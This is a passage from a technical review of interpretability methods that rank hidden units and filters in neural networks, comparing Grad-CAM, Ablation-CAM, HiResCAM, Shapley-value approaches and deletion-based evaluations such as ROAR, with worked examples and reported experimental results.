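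Still, it was fair of Dhamdhere and colleagues to test internal influence by removing units. Leino and colleagues also set units to zero to show that their ranking finds the important ones, and class experts depend on the ranking doing so. The test would have been fairer if Dhamdhere and colleagues had averaged influence over a class and judged every score on the same channels. In comparisons so far, gradient times activation has been better at predicting the effect of removing a single unit, and it is also much faster. When several units can replace one another, though, it may give all of them a score near zero, while conductance still gives them credit.

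Recent studies often use scores based on a path. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies integrated gradients to internal neurons to find those that harm a model's performance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) warns that gradient times activation is noisy when computed at a single point. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses conductance to help choose between vision-language models, and computes it with the equivalence that Shrikumar and colleagues proved. Researchers also use integrated gradients to estimate the effects of interventions in language models.

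The choice of baseline and of points along the path remains open. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) studies models that predict whether a document answers a search query. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so the baseline should be an input to which the model assigns equal probability of being relevant or not relevant. The paper also describes a refinement that takes most of its points from the part of the path where the model's decision changes, since gradients elsewhere have little to do with the decision.

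*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) distributes the output for one class backwards over the units, layer by layer, without following a path. This gives each unit a separate score for every class, whereas its activation is the same whichever class is being scored.

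## Weighting feature maps by gradient or by removal

A channel's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. Weighting each channel's grid and combining them produces a heatmap of where in the image the evidence for a class lies. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both do this with the same channels and steps, and differ only in how they get the weights. Grad-CAM takes them from gradients, while Ablation-CAM gets them by removing one channel at a time.

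### From weights to heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to complex patterns but still record where they occur. In VGG-16 each of these grids has 14 × 14 positions. Write Aₖ for the grid of channel k. Its Grad-CAM weight is

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, use the relative drop in the class score instead:

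wₖ = (S − Sₖ) / S

Here Sₖ is the score after setting the whole channel to zero. The two methods are identical from here on. They multiply each grid by its weight, add the results into a single grid, and set negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added that last step to keep only the places that support the class, and the heatmaps located the class less well without it. Both methods then rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

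The Grad-CAM weight is a channel's internal influence, computed for a single image and averaged over positions, so the activation affects the result only when the weight multiplies the channel's grid of activations. In Ablation-CAM the activation counts twice, because it also affects how far the score drops when the channel is removed.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to find a bias in a VGG-16 they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network classified only 82 percent of test images correctly, and the heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network reached 90 percent on a more balanced test set.

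### Two channels in opposite orders

Suppose each channel is a 2 × 2 grid and the network computes the score S = 2 × mean(A₁) + 0.5 × mean(A₂). Channel 1 has an activation of 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 has 0 at the top left, 8 at the bottom right and 4 at the other two positions. The score is 1 + 2 = 3.

| Channel | Mean activation | Grad-CAM weight | Score without the channel | Ablation-CAM weight |
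|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 2/3 |

Grad-CAM ranks channel 1 first because it measures how sensitive the class score is to each channel, while Ablation-CAM ranks channel 2 first because it measures how much each channel contributes to the score. The heatmaps below are divided by their largest value.

| Position | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
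|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top left and bottom right contribute equally to the score, but the top left looks only an eighth as important in the Ablation-CAM heatmap because the method counts the activation twice. Ablation-CAM therefore ranks the channels correctly by their effect on the score but gets the heatmap wrong. Grad-CAM ranks the channels incorrectly but gets the heatmap right, though a correct heatmap is no longer guaranteed when there are nonlinear layers between the channels and the score.

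The relative drop is also unreliable when the class score is close to zero. If the final layer adds a constant of −2.9, the score is 0.1 and the two Ablation-CAM weights become 10 and 20. With a constant of −3.1, the score is −0.1 and the weights become −10 and −20, which reverses the order of the channels and leaves the heatmap blank once negative values are removed. With a constant of −3, the score is zero and the weights are undefined.

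Dividing the weights by the image's score, S, hardly matters for a single image with a positive score, since rescaling removes the shared denominator, but it matters a lot for a ranking averaged over a class. An image with a score of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with a score of 3, even if removing each channel lowers both scores by the same amount. Using the plain drop, S − Sₖ, where Sₖ is the score with channel k removed, avoids the problem.

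### Hiding the rest of the image

Desai and Ramaswamy tested the heatmaps on ImageNet's validation images. They kept only the highest-valued pixels, the same number for both methods, and measured how far the class score fell. The last two columns give the percentage of images on which each method's heatmap did better.

| Network and pixels kept | Drop in score, Ablation-CAM, % | Drop in score, Grad-CAM, % | Ablation-CAM better | Grad-CAM better |
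|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 30% | 26.6 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 31.2 |
| VGG-16, 50% | 22.6 | 28.7 | 59.0 | 28.6 |
| AlexNet, 20% | 58.5 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 20.0 | 21.4 | 46.8 | 36.1 |

Ablation-CAM clearly outperforms Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers between the channels and the score. On ResNet-50 the results are similar, with a drop in probability of 31.0 percent for Ablation-CAM and 31.7 percent for Grad-CAM. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this because ResNet-50 averages its channels and has no such stack of layers. But the two methods can rank channels in opposite orders in this kind of network, as the two-channel example shows. The similar results on ResNet-50 suggest that quite different channel rankings can produce heatmaps of similar quality.

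*Grad-CAM++* (2017) modifies the gradient weights because Grad-CAM favours channels that respond to large areas. In its example, three channels get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the parts of the image that activate the channels with smaller weights fade from the heatmap. The paper reported better results than Grad-CAM, but Desai and Ramaswamy attribute them to larger heatmaps, which leave more of the image visible. When both methods kept 30 percent of the pixels, Grad-CAM++ did worse on VGG-16. The score fell by 45.7 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for Grad-CAM. On AlexNet, Grad-CAM++ still did better.

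### The argument from vanishing gradients

Desai and Ramaswamy also argue that gradients are unreliable when an output is saturated. They give examples from a VGG-16, mostly photographs containing two kinds of object. In these photographs, Grad-CAM's heatmap for one class also covers the other object, while Ablation-CAM's is more specific. They chose the photographs to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

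The argument is strongest when the gradient is taken of the class probability rather than the class score. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the example of an axolotl image that ResNet-18 classifies correctly with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM misses the animal when it uses the gradient of the probability but finds it when it uses that of the class score, as Selvaraju and colleagues do. If all the gradients shrink by the same factor, rescaling restores the heatmap, unless the computer has rounded them to zero. A gradient that vanishes for only some channels can distort the weights, for instance when ReLUs in the fully connected layers output zero.

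### Averaging over positions

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to a different part of the formula, the averaging of a channel's gradients, because it assumes that the channel means the same thing everywhere in the image. Suppose a channel has only two positions, with an activation of 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the score is S = 3 × left − right = 1. The gradients are 3 and −1, so the Grad-CAM weight is 1 and the heatmap values are 1 and 2. The heatmap is strongest on the right, even though activation there lowers the score.

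Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

HiResCAM = sum over k of (∂S/∂Aₖ × Aₖ), separately at each position

In the example this gives 3 and −2, and only the left side remains after negative values are set to zero. HiResCAM is gradient times activation without the final sum over positions. Here 3 and −2 add up to 1, which is exactly how much the score would fall without the channel, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 3. The averaging in Grad-CAM can therefore mislead people who rank channels as well as people who look at the picture.

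Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The gradients there are that layer's weights, so the products of gradients and activations are the terms the network adds up to get the score. If the network averages each channel first, as ResNets do, all positions in a channel have the same gradient, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. Neither method is guaranteed to be exact for VGG-16, which has more than one fully connected layer. The proof also applies to positions in the last convolutional layer's grid, each of which depends on a large area of the photograph.

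To see how much the averaging matters in practice, they modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that neither averages its channels, and used 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection in which objects are outlined. Grad-CAM's average distance from the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and class, while HiResCAM's was always 0. But they calculate those locations with the HiResCAM formula, so HiResCAM's distance had to be 0, and the results show only that the two methods produce different heatmaps.

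*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) provides a more independent test. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM-based methods, including Grad-CAM, could still highlight that part.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlap slightly better with the outlined objects (31.8 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM, on the modified ResNet). Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin rightly say that neither result makes Grad-CAM's heatmaps more faithful. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap should highlight the tracks.

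Cai partly defends averaging on the grounds that gradients at single positions can be noisy or vanish. The activations preserve the layout of the image, so a method that relies more on them may give a better heatmap. This argument is plausible for deep stacks of nonlinear layers, but it doesn't justify Grad-CAM's averaging in the case covered by the proof, where the gradients are exact.

Cai compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Multiplying the images by the heatmap lowered VGG-16's confidence by 22.7 percent with Grad-CAM and 25.1 percent with HiResCAM. Hiding the highlighted areas instead lowered it by 38.7 percent with Grad-CAM and 35.7 percent with HiResCAM. Both results favour Grad-CAM, but they don't settle which method is better, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps were also larger. Larger heatmaps improve the results of both tests, since they leave more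 of the image visible in the first and hide more of it in the second.

### Comparisons on newer networks

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM on eight networks and 2,000 ImageNet images. The combined score below is higher for heatmaps that preserve the network's confidence, cover little of the image and stay the same when recomputed on the masked image.

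| Networks | Combined score, Grad-CAM | Combined score, Ablation-CAM | Confidence lost, Grad-CAM, % | Confidence lost, Ablation-CAM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that average their channels | 0.801 | 0.780 | 15.3 | 19.2 |
| Three VGGs | 0.744 | 0.751 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| Two vision transformers | 0.172 | 0.439 | 78.5 | 56.2 |

The first row fits the two-channel example, since Grad-CAM's heatmap is exact when the readout is linear. On the VGGs, Grad-CAM preserves more confidence than Ablation-CAM, the reverse of what Desai and Ramaswamy found. Heatmap size may again be the reason, because Khadka and colleagues didn't fix the number of pixels and Grad-CAM's heatmaps were about 14 percent larger. Cai warns that a "Fake-CAM" highlighting every pixel except one scores almost perfectly on preserving confidence. Ablation-CAM also took over a second per image on the convolutional networks and 6.9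 seconds on the transformers, while Grad-CAM never averaged more than 0.05 seconds.

Other methods also keep the heatmap but compute the weights differently. LIFT-CAM gets its weights from DeepLIFT, and Integrated Grad-CAM averages gradients along a path. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that LIFT-CAM outperforms Grad-CAM in tests that insert or delete the highlighted pixels, but concludes that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithful, high-resolution heatmaps with little computation on any model.

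### Why transformers are different

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. It has no convolutional channels, so people who apply Grad-CAM usually treat each position in the list as a channel and arrange the patches in a grid. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or related methods on these networks and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. They also identify six places within a single transformer block where the features could be taken, and the choice changes what the heatmap means.

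The choice of layer can also determine whether the method works at all. Many vision transformers predict the class from an extra token that gathers information from the patches. Nothing uses the patch tokens after the last block, so the gradient of the class score with respect to them at that point is exactly zero. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of a small vision transformer and got 0.492 on a deletion test where lower is better. A random heatmap got 0.480, and attention rollout, which follows the flow of attention between tokens, got 0.221. If the features came from that layer's output, the zero gradients alone could explain Grad-CAM's failure.

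The choice of layer also matters in Cai's experiments, which include Swin transformers. These models average over positions before the final layer. As a control, Cai used RandomCAM, which gives every channel a random weight between −1 and 1. On the smallest Swin, with features taken just before the averaging, Grad-CAM had a combined score of 75.1 out of 100, against 45.4 for RandomCAM. With features from the start of the last block, Grad-CAM did no better than RandomCAM. Only two of the methods beat RandomCAM there, and Cai suspects they just highlight whatever is in the foreground.

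*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04) on one test of Grad-CAM's faithfulness. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also stayed below 0.08, so the test may not distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones.

### Judging the channels themselves

A good heatmap is weak evidence that the channel ranking behind it is correct. If two channels have identical feature maps, moving weight from one to the other can reverse their ranks without changing the heatmap. When hundreds of channels overlap, many different weightings can produce nearly the same heatmap.

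RandomCAM shows that the weights matter. On ResNet-50, heatmaps from random weights lowered the network's confidence by 67.4 percent, against 13.8 percent for Grad-CAM. However, random weights also give many channels the wrong sign. A control that kept the signs and shuffled only the sizes would better test whether the channels are ranked correctly.

DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues, looks for a small set of channels that preserves the network's prediction when all the others are set to zero. It removes groups of channels, keeps any removal that leaves the prediction unchanged, and tries smaller groups when no group of the current size can be removed. The aim is a set from which no single channel can be removed without changing the prediction. On vision transformers it removes patches instead of channels, so its good results there are not evidence about the ranking of channels.

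For networks that average their channels, Khadka and colleagues save time by testing each channel only once. They say that the guarantee still holds, but it doesn't always. Suppose three channels add 2, 2 and −3 to a class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1. Removing either of the first two would make the lead −1, so the method keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the first two could now be removed without losing the lead, but the method doesn't test them again.

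## Dividing credit among interacting filters

A unit's contribution depends on which other units are present, and a score measured in an otherwise intact network can't show this dependence. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages a unit's contribution over all possible combinations of the other units.

### Two units that can replace each other

In the earlier example, the score is f = min(1, a + b) and both activations are 1, so removing either unit alone has no effect. Both gradients are also 0, because a small change to either activation leaves the sum above 1. Single-unit ablation and gradients therefore rank a and b alongside units that do nothing, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

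To calculate the Shapley values, start with both units removed and add them back one at a time. There are two possible orders:

| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first unit added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, 1/2, and the two values add up to the whole score.

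Language models also contain units that compensate when others are removed. GPT-2-small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much to that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

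Gong and colleagues prove that a unit's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model may not be enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect with and without the three main heads present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the example, b's effect grows from 0 to 1 once a is gone. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary ablation. A gradient-based score did equally well when they compared its values before and after the removal, so the comparison matters more than the choice between gradients and ablation. However, the method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

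### Two units that need each other

If the score is instead a × b, with both activations again at 1, neither unit raises the score without the other. The unit added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders again gives each unit a Shapley value of 1/2.

| | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing either unit alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
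| Gradient times activation, each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The separate ablation effects add up to 0 when the units are interchangeable and 2 when both are indispensable, although the joint effect is 1 in both cases. The Shapley values correctly add up to 1, but they don't show which case applies, which is what someone deleting units most needs to know. Subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect does show this. The difference, called the interaction, is 1 for the interchangeable units and −1 for the indispensable ones.

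*ApproxBrain* (2026) measured a pair of the second kind in a simulated walking circuit based on a map of biological neurons. Removing either neuron made the circuit fail at the task, so the interaction was −0.89. For 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, the interaction was exactly 0 because removing those neurons changed nothing.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to all the filters of large image networks. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in the set S work normally. With n filters in total, the value of filter i is

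φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S)

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. In words, take the average gain from adding the filter to sets of a given size, then average over all sizes from 0 to n − 1. This is equivalent to averaging over all orders, as in the example.

Shapley proved that only this way of dividing the total meets three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance gets 0, filters that always make the same difference get equal values, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values. The values add up to the difference between the full network's performance and that of a network with every filter removed, although Ghorbani and Zou write that they add up to the full network's performance. The distinction hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but with two classes, a network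 with every filter removed still gets about half of its answers right by guessing.

V can be any measurable number, including accuracy, which gradient methods can't use directly. Ghorbani and Zou used overall accuracy, recall for a single class, accuracy on a fairness benchmark, and vulnerability to attack. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over validation images, without retraining the network.

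### Sampling the orders

Ghorbani and Zou's main network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters before the final layer. These filters can form 2 to the power of 17,216 possible sets, a number with 5,183 digits, so nobody can compute the values exactly. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by removing the filters one by one in random orders and recording each change in performance.

Two shortcuts avoid most of the computation. The first stops working through an ordering of the filters once accuracy falls below a threshold, and counts the remaining filters in that ordering as contributing 0. (The paper gives the threshold as 20 percent in one place and 10 percent in another.) The second treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for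 each filter's value and continues to sample only the filters whose interval includes the current 100th-highest value. If that value is 0.002 and a filter's interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.0008, the filter is almost certainly not in the top 100, so the algorithm stops sampling it. The algorithm ends when no interval includes the cutoff.

On a smaller network, SqueezeNet, the bandit method needed 8.7 percent as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988. On Inception-v3, the bandit method still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

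The method is designed to find the highest-ranked filters and is less suitable for ordering the lowest-ranked ones. Dividing an accuracy of 74 percent among 17,216 filters gives an average value of about 0.004 percentage points, but the algorithm's error tolerance is 0.01 points. The algorithm therefore can't reliably order the thousands of ordinary filters, which are the ones a person pruning the network would want to compare.

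### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 percent. Removing 20 lowered it to 8 percent, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. But the top filters tend to be in early layers, where removal usually does more damage, so random filters from the same layers would have been a better control.

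When filters were ranked by conductance, about twice as many had to be removed to cause the same loss of accuracy. Neuron Shapley had an advantage because both it and the test measure the accuracy lost when filters are removed. Ghorbani and Zou say that the two methods need similar amounts of computation, and report 19 hours for conductance. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. With the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, the 100 images and 50 steps that Ghorbani and Zou used would take about 5,000 forward and backward passes for all the filters together, instead of the 46 million they report.

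To find filters for one class, they used recall on 25 images as V and left out the 20 percent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they show, removing the top 40 filters made the network much worse at recognising the class but left overall accuracy intact. Their ranking worked better than ranking filters by weight size, response strength or the effect of removing each filter alone. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy to 20 percent, compared with 64 percent when filters were ranked by conductance. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, compared with 40 percent for conductance. The test used only 25 images, but the gap of 11 images after the first 10 removals is unlikely to be due to chance.

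Leaving out the generally important filters helps explain why overall accuracy survived. It also means the list omits some of what the class depends on. Bau and colleagues found that much of what a class needs is shared with other classes, and this procedure can exclude those shared units.

### Removing filters to repair a network

A negative value means that a filter lowers performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in a SqueezeNet that identified gender correctly in 98 percent of celebrity photographs but in only 54.7 percent of a benchmark's photographs of Black women. The benchmark represents Black and white women and men equally. They used half of it to find the filters with the most negative values and the other half for testing. Removing those filters raised accuracy on Black women to 81.9 percent and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Choosing the filters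 by conductance instead raised the average to 88.7 percent.

In another experiment, an attacker made tiny changes to images so that Inception-v3 would assign them to a randomly chosen wrong class. Here V was the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the success rate from nearly 100 to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 percent. When conductance was used to choose the filters, 20 had to be removed, and accuracy fell to 53.2 percent. Removing the top 16 also lowered the success rate of attacks designed on other networks, by 37 percent on average. But Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the modified network.

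### Shapley values for pruning

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, argue that Shapley values are also better than gradients for choosing what to delete. Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two numbers with four units, one of which is useless. The gradient of the loss is zero for all four units, while the Shapley value is zero only for the useless one. They attribute this to the gradient measuring only the effect of small changes. But this network makes no errors, and the derivative of a squared error is zero whenever the error is zero, as Mozer and Smolensky knew. The gradient of the output would not be zero for the three useful units.

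Their experiments are more convincing. They removed filters from one layer at a time of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining. The average rise in loss was 0.31 with Shapley values, 0.47 with gradient times activation and 0.48 with random removal. Part of the gain may come from how they combine Shapley values across images. They rank filters by the mean value plus two standard deviations, which protects filters that matter a lot on only some images. They didn't compare Shapley values with ordinary ablation.

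### Objections to the average

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every level of damage, from an intact network to one with no filters left. Removing about 10 percent of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks it. A filter is equally likely to fall anywhere in a random removal order, so in about nine orders out of ten the network has already failed before that filter is removed. The filter's value therefore depends mostly on what it does in networks missing up to 1,700 other filters. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a measure of importance should refer to all these reduced models. The experiment shows that the top 30 filters clearly matter in the intact network too, but this doesn't follow from the definition of the Shapley value.

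The values also depend on how one removes a unit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, but replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same across questions. Considering more subsets would not remove this discrepancy, since the effects of these neurons added up.

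Averaging a unit's contribution over all orders also gives credit to redundant units. In the min(1, a + b) example, each unit gets half of the score, although removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) suggests taking the minimum contribution over all orders instead, which gives a and b a value of 0. This correctly identifies each as dispensable, but it doesn't show that removing both would lower the output. The method also assumes that a unit that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one. This is false in the a × b example, where a adds 0 on its own and 1 when b is present. Its minimum is therefore 0, although the output depends on it.

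### Removing a few percent at a time

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid the most damaged networks by removing only a random 5 percent of a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters at a time. They record how far the correct class is ahead of its closest rival, and repeat this 100,000 times. A linear regression then gives each filter a score for each image, and the sum of the scores in any set of filters predicts the effect of removing that set.

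Unlike the Shapley value, this score can distinguish the two examples. If each unit is missing 5 percent of the time, removing a changes min(1, a + b) only when b is missing, so its average effect is 0.05. Removing a changes a × b only when b is present, so its average effect there is 0.95. Averaging over all levels of damage from 0 to 100 percent would make both effects 1/2, the Shapley value.

For new random sets of 5 percent of the filters, the predictions correlated at 0.65 with the measured results, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone. Conductance and internal influence did worse. The regression had an advantage in this test because it learned from sets of the same size, but the scores were useful for smaller sets too. Removing eight filters lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent while preserving overall accuracy.

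### How much do units interact?

If interactions are rare, a simple ranking is good enough. Yavuz tested this on groups of 12 neurons in three language models, measuring all 4,096 subsets of each group. The test was inspired by an example in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The summed effects of single neurons explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets, though the actual effects were only about 80 percent as large as the sums. Of 2,112 pairs of neurons, 22 clearly interacted.

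In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This can happen without any interaction between the neurons. If each of 12 neurons shifts the score by 1 and the answer changes after a shift of more than 5, any six neurons are enough.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of neurons in two language models and also found little reason to correct an additive ranking. But both studies chose neurons with large measured or estimated individual effects, so they were unlikely to include dormant backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that one early layer in GPT-2 partly compensates for two others.

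Random removals can reveal backups even when their locations are unknown. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted decision trees, which can represent interactions, to the resulting accuracy. Using the trees to choose which heads to prune preserved more accuracy than using an additive model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interactions are not needed to find the five most important heads for maths. Its additive method needed 300 evaluations to do about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, although Butler and colleagues had used 5,000. The two conclusions are compatible because a few strong heads stand out individually, whereas pruning removes many weak heads together, some of which may be backups for one another.

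### Faster estimates

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small network to predict how well a language model will perform with any given set of layers, then uses the predictions to estimate Shapley values. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sliding window over the layers. Both work with whole layers, and a network has far fewer layers than filters. *ShapleyOG* (2026), a general-purpose estimator, was tested on problems with 13 to 111 features.

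Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, still use random orders, early stopping and a bandit to estimate Shapley values for individual filters. They train a network on a series of tasks and freeze the top filters for each one so that later training can't overwrite them. With ImageNet's classes split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3 percent accuracy, compared with 40.15 percent for a method that stores 20,000 old images. The two methods differ in much more than their ranking, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Shapley values contributed.

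## Checking a ranking by deleting features

Leino, Bau, Dhamdhere and their colleagues all tested their rankings in much the same way, by removing the top-ranked units and measuring how much worse the network became at recognising the class. This is the usual test for any ranking of features. Researchers developed it mostly for pixels and still disagree about what it measures.

### Two orders of deletion

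Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test from binary images to colour photographs. They rank squares of 9 × 9 pixels using a heatmap and replace them one by one with random values, starting with the most relevant. If the ranking is good, the class score falls quickly. They measure this by the average drop from the original score, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and compare it with the drop when squares are replaced in random order.

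Deleting features from the bottom of the ranking upwards gives a second curve, which should stay high for as long as possible. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, deleting the most relevant features first tests whether they are necessary, while deleting the least relevant first tests whether the top features are sufficient. Some researchers start with an empty input and add features instead. Adding the most relevant first produces the same inputs as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order.

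The area between the two curves combines both tests. In the three-unit example near the start, S = 2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃, and the units contribute 1, 2 and −1 to a score of 2. Gradient times activation ranks unit 2 first, then unit 1, then unit 3.

| Units deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, most relevant first | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Score, least relevant first | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

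The average gap over the three deletions is 2. The plain gradient ranks the units 1, 2, 3, which gives an average gap of 1.33. Random orders average 0, and the reverse of the best order gives −2.

Real rankings can also do worse than random ones. Samek and colleagues found this for rankings based on gradients on one collection of photographs, with a network trained on a different collection.

### From pixels to hidden units

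The same calculation works for hidden units, and the DFKI catalogue mentions deleting internal activations as an extension. Setting one unit to zero may be less disruptive than blanking part of an image, because a unit's output after ReLU is exactly zero on many ordinary images, while a grey patch is unusual in a photograph.

Setting many units to zero can give the later layers a combination of values that they may never have received before. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10 percent of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks the network. A random tenth of the filters is unlikely to hold nearly everything the network has learned, so much of the damage probably comes from the unfamiliar state of the remaining layers. The main objection to deleting pixels therefore also applies to deleting many units.

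### Lost information or a strange input?

A class score may fall because the deleted features carried information about the class, or because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information needed to recognise the classes was still in the remaining pixels.

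Comparing a ranking with random deletion doesn't fully solve this problem, because different rankings produce different kinds of strange image. Deleting pixels by one ranking may remove a whole object, while using another may leave speckles across the image. Gradients could have an unfair advantage, since they identify the pixels the network is most sensitive to. Deleting those pixels might disrupt the network even if they contain little information about the class.

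### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the altered training images. The lower its accuracy on the altered test images, the better the ranking. They applied this to 18 ranking methods on ImageNet, a collection of food photographs and a collection of bird photographs. They also tested keeping only the top pixels. In total, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs.

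The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. The edge filter highlights outlines with a fixed calculation that doesn't use the network. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared adds random noise to 15 copies of the image and averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies.

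| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
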